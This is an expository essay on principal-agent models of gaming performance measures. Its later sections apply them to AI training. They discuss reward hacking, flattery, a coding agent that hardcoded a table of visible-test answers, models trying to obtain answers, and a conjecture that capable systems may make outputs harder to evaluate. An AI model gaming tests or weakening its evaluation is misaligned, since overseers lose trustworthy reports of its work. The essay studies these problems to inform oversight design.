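Kleinberg and Raghavan's method can wrongly approve a grading scheme if the principal overlooks even one trick. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and cannot assign probabilities to what the others might be. She judges each contract by the worst result that any unknown action could bring. The agent is indifferent to risk, and his pay cannot fall below zero.

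In Carroll's example, the principal gives the agent a third of output and knows of one action that would leave him 400 after his costs. He will choose another action only if it leaves him at least as much, so whatever he does, his pay is at least 400 and her two-thirds is at least 800. Many other contracts also guarantee her something, but Carroll proves that a linear contract gives the best guarantee.

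Suppose the known action produces y on average at a cost of c. If the agent gets b per unit of output, the same argument guarantees the principal

(1 − b)(by − c)/b,

which is largest at b = √(c/y). With y = 100 and c = 25, she should offer half, and her guarantee is 25. She would get barely more than that if the agent also had a way to produce just over 50 at no cost.

If she knew that he had no other action, she could offer him 25.01 for an output of 100 and nothing for less, and keep almost 75. But working would then leave him only 0.01 better off. Suppose he can also take a gamble that requires no effort and produces 100 once in a thousand tries and nothing otherwise. The gamble earns him 0.025 on average, so he takes it, and she is left with an average of about 0.075.

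The result depends on there being a minimum on the agent's pay. If the principal could charge him in advance, she would sell him the whole output for 75 and bear no risk. Carroll's linear contract is also the best only among contracts that involve no randomisation. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that whenever the best linear contract pays the agent a positive share, the principal can raise her guaranteed payoff by choosing at random between linear contracts. This assumes she believes that randomising protects her against the worst case.

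Barron and colleagues also arrive at linear pay, but from a narrower concern, that the agent may gamble with his results. Their principal knows what the agent can do. The agent works, sees what result he is heading for, and can then add any gamble that leaves the average result unchanged. Suppose a fund manager earns a bonus of 10 only if profit reaches 100, and he is heading for 90. He can place a bet that gives a 90% chance of a profit of 100 and a 10% chance of zero. The average profit is still 90, but his expected bonus rises from 0 to 9.

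Linear pay removes this temptation, but the principal would not choose it if the agent couldn't gamble. She would instead concentrate rewards on the best results, because that is the cheapest way to motivate an agent who doesn't mind risk and can't be fined. His pay would then curve upwards, and a straight line is the closest she can get to that without encouraging him to gamble. If the agent is risk-averse, the best pay scheme may flatten out at high results, and if gambling costs him something, it can curve slightly upwards. Barron and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies to a salesperson who can move sales from one month to another to take advantage of a bonus.

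Carroll's result guarantees the principal a minimum payoff whatever unknown actions the agent can take, but she may earn much less than she could have if she had known more. Barron and colleagues identify the most profitable contract when the agent can game it in one known way, and do not consider other forms of gaming.

Neither result repairs a distorted measure, because both models pay the agent for output that the principal values. Suppose she instead offers half of a measured output, and the agent has an effortless trick that yields a measured output of 60 but nothing of value. The trick earns him 30, compared with 25 from honest work, so he uses it and she loses 30. If unknown tricks like this are possible, any payment might reward a worthless action, so by Carroll's own standard her best contract is no reward at all. A cap on gaming would help here too, because if she knows that gaming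 can add at most 10 to the measure, her guarantee falls only from 25 to 15. Similarly, linear pay stops the fund manager from gambling to reach a target, but it still rewards him for overstating his profits.

### Who adapts faster

The usual model has the principal publish a rule and leave it in place while people respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, point out that online platforms often update their rules faster than people respond, which in effect makes the people the leaders and the platform the follower. If an email provider leaves its spam filter alone for months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets past it. But if the provider retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, a spammer should choose the message that does best after the filter has adapted to it.

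Zrnic and colleagues prove that when the principal and the agents both learn from experience and adapt at sufficiently different speeds, they end up at the outcome of the game in which the slower side leads.

Following can be better for the lender. Suppose every borrower can inflate his score by g at a cost of g²/2, and each point is worth one unit of credit. If the lender sets her formula once a year, each borrower adds 1 point at a cost of 0.5, and she subtracts 1 from every score. If she instead corrects the formula as soon as the average score moves, borrowers as a group gain nothing by inflating, so their best choice is to leave their scores alone. Her predictions are equally accurate in both cases, but each borrower saves 0.5 in the second. Zrnic and colleagues find that both sides prefer the agents to lead in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes,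 when agents can change their features but not the outcome.

This argument treats the population as one player. A single borrower among a million barely moves the average, so he still gains by inflating his score even if the lender corrects her formula every minute. The reversal is therefore most plausible when agents can coordinate, and they may then use it against the principal. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-sharing platforms, where drivers sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and logged back on once fares had risen. A principal who constantly refits her formula also loses the advantage of committing to a flatter scoring rule than the data would support.

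### Agents who learn what nobody checks

Even when the rule stays the same, the agent may need time to find its weak points. Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Learning to Game the System*, model a worker with two tasks that both matter to the firm. The firm's performance measure responds mainly to one task, and at first neither side knows which. If the worker skips a task and nobody notices, he learns that he can safely skip it again, but the firm doesn't know he has learned this. The firm can replace the measure at a cost, and the new one may respond mainly to the other task, which would make what he learned useless.

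In a simplified example, suppose skipping a task saves the worker 1 a year, and he values each year's saving at 0.9 of the previous year's. He has an even chance of skipping the task that the firm checks, in which case he is caught and loses his future in the job, worth L to him. Otherwise, he can keep skipping the unchecked task every year until the measure changes. The table shows how large L must be to keep him working on both tasks.

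| When the firm replaces the measure | Later savings if he isn't caught | Smallest L that keeps him working |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 11 |
| Every fourth year | up to 2.4 | 4.4 |
| At random, with a chance of 1/4 each year | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| At random, with a chance of 1/2 each year | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Replacing the measure makes the knowledge less valuable, so a weaker threat is enough. With a fixed four-year schedule, the temptation is greatest just after a replacement, when the worker could use what he learned for three more years. Random replacement at the same average rate makes the temptation equal every year, at a level below the fixed schedule's peak.

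In Li and colleagues' model, the threat is the loss of future discretionary bonuses, so how strong the threat is depends on how much the firm and the worker value the future. The firm can keep one measure forever if they value it highly, but no arrangement works if they value it very little. In between, the best policy is to replace the measure with the same probability every period, as long as replacement isn't too expensive, even though the worker is not gaming the measure. An outsider might see these changes as a waste, since the old measure still seems to be working.

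The advice differs if the worker would gradually discover the weak point just by doing his job. He has probably learned little soon after a change, so an early replacement would achieve little. Li and colleagues find that in this case it can be best to keep the measure for a fixed number of periods before replacing it. They see this pattern in the US job-training agencies to which Courty and Marschke applied their test. Agencies learned to time trainees' graduation dates to make their results look better, and the Department of Labor repeatedly changed its rules on when to record a trainee's employment. General Electric's history seems closer to random replacement. From the 1970s it overhauled its evaluation system from time to time, to emphasise different goals rather than to stop gaming. Employees still learned to game the company's peer reviews so that everyone could get a good rating.

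Changing the measure would not make the worker's knowledge of the tasks obsolete if the firm can judge him only by his final output and one task affects that output more than the other. The firm may then do better to tell him which task matters more and ask only for that one. Li and colleagues find that, for some levels of patience, the firm should reveal this at a random time. Its performance then falls, even though it has followed the best available policy throughout.

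### People who respond with biases

A school that selects pupils by the number of books at home raised its threshold from 50 to 69, assuming that each family would be willing to buy up to 19 books to get in. The school can infer this willingness from the prices only if families compare costs and benefits exactly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces this exact comparison with prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risky choices. In that theory, people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and overrate small chances.

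Suppose families see the money they spend on books as a loss and count it double. Each will then buy at most 9 books. With the threshold at 69 instead of the correct 59, the school turns away families with 50 to 59 books, whom it wanted to admit. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence, because the rule guards against gaming that never happens.

Loss aversion can also increase gaming. If families already think of the place as theirs, the fear of losing it might make it worth 3 to them instead of 2. They will then buy up to 29 books, so families who started with only 40 can reach a threshold of 69. This is under-defence, where people game more than the rule allows for. We therefore can't treat the exact response as an upper or lower limit on gaming without knowing what people compare their situation with.

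Lv and colleagues also count overshooting the threshold as under-defence, such as buying 25 books when 19 would do. With a single threshold, overshooting wastes money but does not change who gets in. The rule becomes less accurate only when people the school expected to give up try anyway.

The school can correct for a bias that every family shares by changing the threshold. But if half the families count the cost of books double and the other half value the place at 3, no single threshold is right for both groups, just as when rich and poor families differ in what they can afford. Differences in bias therefore cause the same problem as differences in gaming ability, and may be harder to correct because a school can find out families' incomes more easily than their biases.

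Lv and colleagues train their classifier against simulated responses that include all three biases, and report that it performs well on synthetic and real data across a range of behaviour. To use such a method, a principal would need to estimate how strong each bias is among the people she is judging. If she misjudges their strength, she will again defend too much or too little.

Inexact responses also soften some of the theory's more extreme results. A bonus of 0.01 an hour was enough to make the homeowner's builder stop taking any care. A real builder might not notice such a small bonus, or might not think it worth changing his habits.

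### Agents who care about the work itself

In most of these models, the agent doesn't care what he produces, though he will make some effort without extra pay. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, find that when agents do care, the principal can often do better with someone who cares more than she does about whatever she measures badly than with someone who shares her preferences.

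In their model, a manager divides a fixed amount of resources between two goals, say profit and the environment. As in Baker's model, he learns the circumstances before he decides, so he knows how much an extra unit of resources would add to each goal and to its measure. The principal pays him b₁ per unit of measured profit and b₂ per unit of measured environmental performance. She prefers to spend a share a* on profit unless circumstances favour something else, and he prefers a share α. Departing from his preferred share lowers his payoff by c/2 times the square of the departure, and departing from hers lowers her payoff by k/2 times the square.

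Let ρ₁ be the correlation, across circumstances, between what extra resources add to profit and what they add to measured profit, and let ρ₂ be the same for the environment. If all these effects are equally variable, with an average and a variance of 1, the best manager for the principal has

α = a* + (ρ₂ − ρ₁)/(3c + k).

For example, suppose a* = 0.5, c = k = 1, the profit measure is good (ρ₁ = 0.9) and the environmental measure is poor (ρ₂ = 0.1). The best manager then has a preferred share of 0.3, so left to himself he would spend 70 percent on the environment.

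| Manager and pay | b₁ | b₂ | Average share spent on profit | Gain in surplus over no rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her preference, both rates halved | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.114 |
| Shares her preference, best rates | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.152 |
| Prefers 0.3, best rates | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.165 |

Rewards are useful here because they make the manager act on what he knows. The principal wants him to respond strongly to good opportunities for profit, so she sets b₁ high, but this also leads him to put more resources into profit when there is no special opportunity. She can't correct the imbalance by raising b₂ without encouraging him to improve his score on a poor environmental measure. A manager biased towards the environment offsets the imbalance. In the example, his bias exactly cancels the average effect of his pay on how he divides resources, and she can reward profit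 more strongly than before.

This differs from the usual advice for tasks that compete, which is to weaken all incentives so that the measured task doesn't crowd out the other. Halving both rates reduces the imbalance from 0.63 to 0.57, but the manager then responds less to his information, and the surplus falls. Chaigneau and Sahuguet's principal weakens only the reward for what she measures badly and strengthens the other reward. She also can't solve the problem by giving each goal to a different person, since there is only one decision to make.

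Only a moderate bias helps the principal. In the example, a manager with a preferred share of 0.1 is no better than one who agrees with her, and anyone more extreme is worse. If the environmental measure improves so that ρ₂ is 0.5, the best preferred share moves from 0.3 to 0.4. The principal should hire someone who agrees with her if both measures are useless, because she will then offer no rewards, if both follow the true values exactly, or if the manager knows nothing useful that she doesn't.

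Chaigneau and Sahuguet use the model to explain why companies that profess environmental and social goals often tie very little of their executives' pay to them. In the model, a sincere company would do this if it had hired a manager who already cared about those goals. Critics have called the practice window dressing, and an insincere company would also offer weak rewards for these goals. An observer therefore can't tell the two apart from pay alone and would have to look at whom each company appoints.

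They make a similar argument about hospitals, which could pay doctors for measurable short-term results if they hired doctors who cared about listening to patients and giving advice. But such pay may attract the doctors who most enjoy the procedures it rewards, so the principal has to recognise the preference she is looking for. In a version of the model with many firms and managers, managers who lean towards the badly measured goal can earn the most, which gives other managers a reason to fake that preference.

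## AI systems as the agent

A developer who trains an AI system with rewards faces much the same problem as a principal who pays an agent according to a measure. She wants good answers, V, but cannot reward their quality directly, so she rewards a score, M. For a chatbot, the score often comes from a reward model, a second AI system trained to predict which answers people prefer. For a system that writes software, it may be the share of tests the software passes. The developer leads by choosing the score. Training then adjusts the system until its answers score well, and this adjustment replaces the agent's best response.

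### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward to an incomplete contract, one that leaves out circumstances that matter to the parties. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that complete contracts are usually impossible because people can't foresee every case, writing them all down costs too much, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Developers face similar limits when they specify rewards. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle around targets that gave points without finishing the race.

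Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to pay for breakages or lose her good name. A robot rewarded for each box has no such reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems that can consult outside norms as the worker does.

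They also apply two lessons from contract theory. The first is that when a contract can't cover everything that matters, it can be best to sell the business to the agent, so that he bears all the consequences. Similarly, developers can train an AI system by rewarding it for broader results. A system that tags photos on a social network could earn rewards for the size of the network as well as for its tags. The second lesson comes from Holmström and Milgrom. If nobody can reliably reward a self-driving car for accommodating other drivers, the developer may have to weaken the car's reward for speed or leave it out.

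A human employee already has his own preferences, whereas a developer sets an AI system's goal. Unlike Chaigneau and Sahuguet's principal, she doesn't have to search for an agent with suitable preferences. But she can set the goal only through rewards and training data, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a conflict of interest arises whenever the reward she writes differs from what she wants.

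### How strongly the system responds

Developers commonly penalise an AI system for departing from the original model, to keep its answers fluent. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. The system maximises its average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The solution is

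p(y) = p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(difference in reward/β). The quantity 1/β acts as the incentive strength, much like b, since halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, just as the salary s had no effect on the agent's effort.

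Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use this formula to choose rewards as a Stackelberg leader would. In their example, the original model answers a political question with a left-leaning answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. If β is 1 and the developer uses the user's values as rewards, the share of neutral answers rises to 23 percent and the user gets 1.23 on average. If the developer sets the rewards at 0 and 3, the share rises to 69 percent and the user gets 1.69. With only two answers, this has the same effect as using the user's values as rewards and cutting β to a third.

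When there are more answers, the pattern of rewards matters as well as their size. Suppose all rewards must lie between zero and a ceiling. Raising the reward for one answer makes it more frequent and all the others proportionally less frequent. The user gains from this exactly when that answer is worth more than the current average. The best rule therefore gives the full reward to every answer worth more than the average value the system achieves under that rule, and nothing to those worth less.

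For example, suppose that the original model gives answers worth 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that β is 1, and that the ceiling is 3.

| Rewards for the answers worth 0, 1 and 2 | Average value to the user |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 2 (the true values) | 1.06 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 1.16 |
| 0, 1.5, 3 (the true values, stretched to the ceiling) | 1.36 |
| 0, 0, 3 (the best rule) | 1.48 |

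The middling answer gets no reward under the best rule because it is worth less than the average of 1.48. Most of the improvement comes from using the whole range of rewards, and only the last 0.12 or so from the threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of this rule on two fairly small language models, using the rewards to steer word choice without retraining. In six comparisons, it raised the average reward by 0.10 to 0.32 over the standard methods. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated its answers at least as good as those of the standard methods in about 67 percent of cases. This figure counts ties as successes, so an equally good method would also score above 50 percent.

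The leader in this game knows V, so she corrects for the original model's tendencies, not for errors in her measure. The tests used a reward model in place of the user, and such models often rank answers differently. When Wang and colleagues had two of them rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts, the models ordered 40 percent of the answer pairs differently and ranked the same answer first for only 20 percent of the prompts. The shaped rewards still beat the standard methods in all three tests scored by a different reward model.

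### The missing wage

If rewards had no ceiling, the developer in this game would make the reward for the best answer as large as she could, because she pays the AI system no wage and loses nothing by raising its reward. An employer, by contrast, has to compensate a human agent for his effort and risk.

A principal whose agent is an AI system is in the same position as one who rewards agents with places in a published ranking. In the two-effort model, she gains from every increase in the incentive strength b as long as gaming destroys less value than work creates, so she has a reason to weaken incentives only if gaming itself does harm. She does pay for computing time, so stronger incentives still cost her something if gaming uses a lot of it.

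The two-effort model treats work and gaming as separate activities, so the agent can do more of one without doing less of the other. An AI system usually gives one answer to a question, so a gamed answer takes the place of a good one. Suppose the original AI system gives a useless answer 79 percent of the time, a good one 20 percent and a gamed one 1 percent, and these score 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The gamed answer is harmless but worthless.

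| Incentive strength 1/β | Good answers | Gamed answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 39% | 5% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 53% | 19% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 45% | 46% | 1.37 |
| 5 | 12% | 88% | 1.88 |

The score rises with each row of the table, but the share of good answers peaks when 1/β is about 2.2. The developer should therefore limit the incentive, even though she pays no wage and gaming causes no damage. Training mainly replaces useless answers with good ones when the incentive is weak, but it mainly replaces good answers with gamed ones when the incentive is strong, because the gamed answers' higher score eventually outweighs their rarity in the original model.

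Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they raised 1/β from 0.5 to 2 with one of the standard methods. The average reward kept rising, but GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as the original model's in fewer than 40 percent of comparisons. Limiting the reward for each word or part of a word to 2 prevented this but lowered the average reward. This limit restricts how far training can move the system from the original model, whether towards good answers or gamed ones, unlike the caps on gaming discussed earlier.

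Promising an AI system a wage does not make up for the lack of a real one. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gave language models 60 office tasks, such as finding a time for a meeting. In some runs, the instructions added that the system's bonus and continued employment depended on success. The success rate was 87 percent with this message and 90 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model and allowing a second attempt at any task raised success to 100 percent, at nearly five times the cost. Three of the four kinds of task were very easy, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the message. Still, the result matches the theory, since nothing the system received depended on the promise, whereas a reward in training works by changing the system itself.

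### Qualities that nobody scores

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, set out to prove that any AI system trained on an incomplete evaluation will neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out. They count this neglect as reward hacking, the usual name in AI research for gaming a reward. They start from five axioms, which they think no alignment researcher should deny:

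- The quality of an output has several dimensions, q₁ to q_N, such as accuracy and brevity.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, where K is less than N.
- The system's effort responds to the evaluation.
- Its total effort is limited.
- Every tool it can use adds at least one new dimension of quality, and so does a fixed share of all pairs of tools.

The last axiom matters only when the number of tools changes. The true value is w₁q₁ + … + w_Nq_N, and effort on each quality has diminishing returns. The system acts as though it gave quality i a weight of

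λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if not.

Here rᵢ is the weight of quality i in the evaluation. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives the system's behaviour relative to the developer's own goal, which the system may have partly absorbed.

In Proposition 1, Wang and Huang prove that the system puts less than the first-best effort into every quality that the evaluation leaves out, unless that quality would get no effort anyway, so the true value is lower than it could be. The omitted qualities keep only a fraction 1 − λ of their true weight and all the others keep more, so some of the limited effort moves to the others. Wang and Huang present this as an application of Holmström and Milgrom's result.

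The proposition proves that some loss occurs, but not that it is large. Suppose there are two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation gives one its true weight and ignores the other. When λ is 0.5, the system puts 80 percent of its effort into the evaluated quality, and the loss is only 5 percent of the first-best. When λ is 0.9, the evaluated quality gets 99 percent of the effort and the loss is 23 percent. Even if the system pursued only the evaluation, the loss would be 29 percent. If the omitted quality is instead worth three times as much as the other, the loss at λ = 0.9 rises to 42 percent.

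With square-root returns, the system's share of the first-best is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights it acts on. In the many-task model, where the agent could also choose its total effort, the share was the squared cosine.

Wang and Huang define a distortion index, Dᵢ, to forecast where a system will go wrong. It is the weight the system acts on for a quality divided by that quality's true weight. The developer can find rᵢ by measuring how the reward model's score changes with each quality, ask experts or users for wᵢ, and estimate λ by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation. For example, if the reward model's raters could not tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasant error, the index for pleasing the user will be high, and the system will tend to flatter.

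They are also wrong to state that an evaluated quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1, because effort depends on how the indices compare with one another. If the evaluation gives its one quality a weight of 0.9 in the earlier example of two equal qualities with λ = 0.5, the index is 0.95 for that quality and 0.5 for the other. The evaluated quality still gets 78 percent of the effort, when the first-best is 50 percent. The ranking correctly shows which quality gets too much effort in this case, provided that the developer has listed every quality that matters.

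### One score for many qualities

Wang and Huang argue that a reward model that gives a single score covers only one dimension, even if it is complex and judges the whole answer at once, because the system can then improve in only one direction and nothing controls the others.

But a single measure is enough if it weights each task or quality in the right proportion. In the many-task model, the principal pays for a single number and still reaches the first-best when that number responds to each task in proportion to the task's true value. Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher can likewise use one weighted grade to make students study. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for systems that learn from rewards by trial and error. They represent each reward function as a vector, leaving out differences that cannot affect which behaviour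 is best. Two reward functions then give the same ranking of all possible ways of behaving if and only if the angle between their vectors is zero. In the example with two qualities, a score equal to q₁ + q₂ would remove the loss for any value of λ.

Proposition 1 therefore depends on some qualities having no effect on the score, not on the number of scores. There is good reason to expect such gaps. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note that a flawed evaluator may give the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. They find the same kind of weakness whether the rewards come from people, other AI systems or automatic checks. An automatic check on the final answer, for example, ignores how the system reached it. An evaluator that could tell the valid proof from the fabricated one would solve that problem and could still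 report a single number.

### More tools and more capable systems

Wang and Huang use the fifth axiom to argue that reward hacking gets worse as systems gain more tools. If half of all pairs of tools matter, quality has at least 33 dimensions with 10 tools and at least 2,575 with 100. A developer who evaluates three dimensions per tool covers about 90 percent of them with 10 tools but at most 12 percent with 100. They show in Proposition 2 that this share falls towards zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

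This part follows from the axioms. The proposition's other conclusion is that the distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a given level of coverage, and the support cited for it is Proposition 1. But Proposition 1 only compares the system with the first-best. It does not imply that the loss grows as coverage falls, and sometimes the loss shrinks. The table extends the example with λ = 0.5 to more qualities. All are equally important, and the evaluation covers one of them.

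| Number of qualities | Coverage | Loss if the evaluated quality keeps a weight of 1 | Loss if its weight equals the number of qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

When the weight stays at 1, the single evaluated quality draws very little effort away from the other 99, which the system still values in proportion. When the weight grows with the number of qualities, the evaluation crowds out everything else. The effect of additional tools therefore depends on how strongly the score drives the system as its tasks grow, which the axioms don't specify. The model also can't produce the unbounded losses that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described, because no quality can fall below zero.

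As a direct test, Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more tools and checking whether the qualities that nobody evaluates get worse.

They also conjecture that above some threshold of capability, a system will put some of its effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate. A weak system gains most from doing more of the work itself, but work has diminishing returns, so a stronger system may at some point gain more by weakening the evaluation. They further conjecture that a more capable system could then leave the developer worse off. They present both conjectures as unproven because the argument needs assumptions about how the gains from manipulation grow with capability.

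### What experiments have measured

Experiments before the current generation of AI systems also showed true value rising and then falling as optimisation pressure grew. Karwowski and colleagues trained simple agents in thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids with rewards on some squares. They gave each agent a proxy at some distance from the true reward and gradually increased the pressure to optimise it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. They explain this by the angle between the two rewards. As long as the angle is small, the agent ends up behaving as it would under the true reward, but beyond a critical angle it switches to a different behaviour. They also cite work by Leo Gao and colleagues, who trained language models against reward models and found the same pattern. The decline was smaller when the reward model was larger or had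 more training data.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI systems that write software over many steps. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small program that reads a data format to a complete operating system. Each task has a written specification, a set of visible tests that check one feature at a time, and a set of hidden tests that check whether the same features work together, as the specification requires. The visible pass rate is the measure, and the hidden pass rate stands in for the true value. A correct program passes every test in both sets.

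Nearly every system passed almost all the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The gap also grew with program length, although length is a rough predictor. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th-percentile gap rises by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points for programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those of over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Giving the systems more attempts did not reliably close the gap.

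Not all of this is gaming. One system that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code, produced a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. But a system can also fail the hidden tests because it is bad at making features work together. The weaker systems had larger gaps, which fits this explanation. It also fits the basic model, where the incentive to game depends on how effective gaming is compared with real work, so a system that finds the real work easier has less to gain from a shortcut.

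Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because connections between features multiply faster than tests do, much as Wang and Huang assume for tools. The long programs had on average nine times as many lines as the short ones but about the same number of visible tests (54 against 53). Some of the increase in the gap may therefore be due to fewer tests per line rather than to length itself.

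*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every leading coding model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest of 20 tasks. The attempts could not succeed because the answers were not available in this experiment. Gui attributes them to shortcuts that the models learned in earlier training where answers did leak. If so, the models were not giving a best response to the current rule. A trained system may keep responding to an old rule, so a developer who repairs the evaluation may also have to train away the habit.

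### Several independent checks

A developer can make gaming harder by checking the same claim in several ways. She might run tests on a system's work, read the log of its actions and ask a second AI system to review the result. Su derives a bound for this case. If the checks catch a false claim of success with probabilities s₁, s₂ and so on, and their errors are independent, the probability that a false claim gets past all of them is

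(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

Two checks that each catch half of the false claims let a quarter through, and three let through an eighth. This product of the checks' miss rates is the probability that a given false claim goes undetected. Su presents it as an upper limit on the gaming rate, which is the share of claimed successes that are false, but that share can be much higher. Suppose a system claims success on 100 tasks but succeeded on only 20. Two such checks let through 20 of the 80 false claims, so half of the claims that the developer accepts are false, although the supposed limit is 25 percent.

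The derivation also assumes that the penalty for a caught false claim is at least as large as the gain from an uncaught one. If the two are equal, a calculating agent would stop making false claims once the checks caught more than half of them. But if the checks catch only 40 percent, false claims still bring a net gain on average. The system in the example then claims success on everything, and 80 percent of its claims are false, above the bound of 60 percent.

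Independence matters more than the number of checks. If each check misses half of the false claims, two independent checks let a quarter through, and ten let through about one in a thousand. If the checks all miss the same ones, half get through no matter how many checks there are.

Training tends to make the errors less independent. If the developer rewards whatever passes all the checks, she reinforces the false claims that every check misses. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues describes how AI systems and their evaluators can develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. A shared blind spot resembles the leaked file in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom, which raised both grades at once. A developer who measured how much her checks' errors overlapped before training would therefore underestimate the overlap afterwards, just as a naive principal underestimates gaming.

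Su acknowledges that the independence assumption fails if the system can influence which check it faces, and recommends that developers report where this assumption fails. The experiments provide little evidence on the bound. In a simulation, basing the review on one measure instead of several raised the gaming rate only from 11.5 to 11.7 percent. In the trial with real language models, the gaming rate was at most 1.7 percent, but the tasks were short and an automatic check followed every one.

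Keeping one check out of training avoids part of the problem. The hidden tests in SpecBench revealed the gap because the systems had not seen them and so could not adjust their programs to pass them. If a developer began to reward systems for passing those tests, the tests would become part of the measure, and the developer would need new ones.
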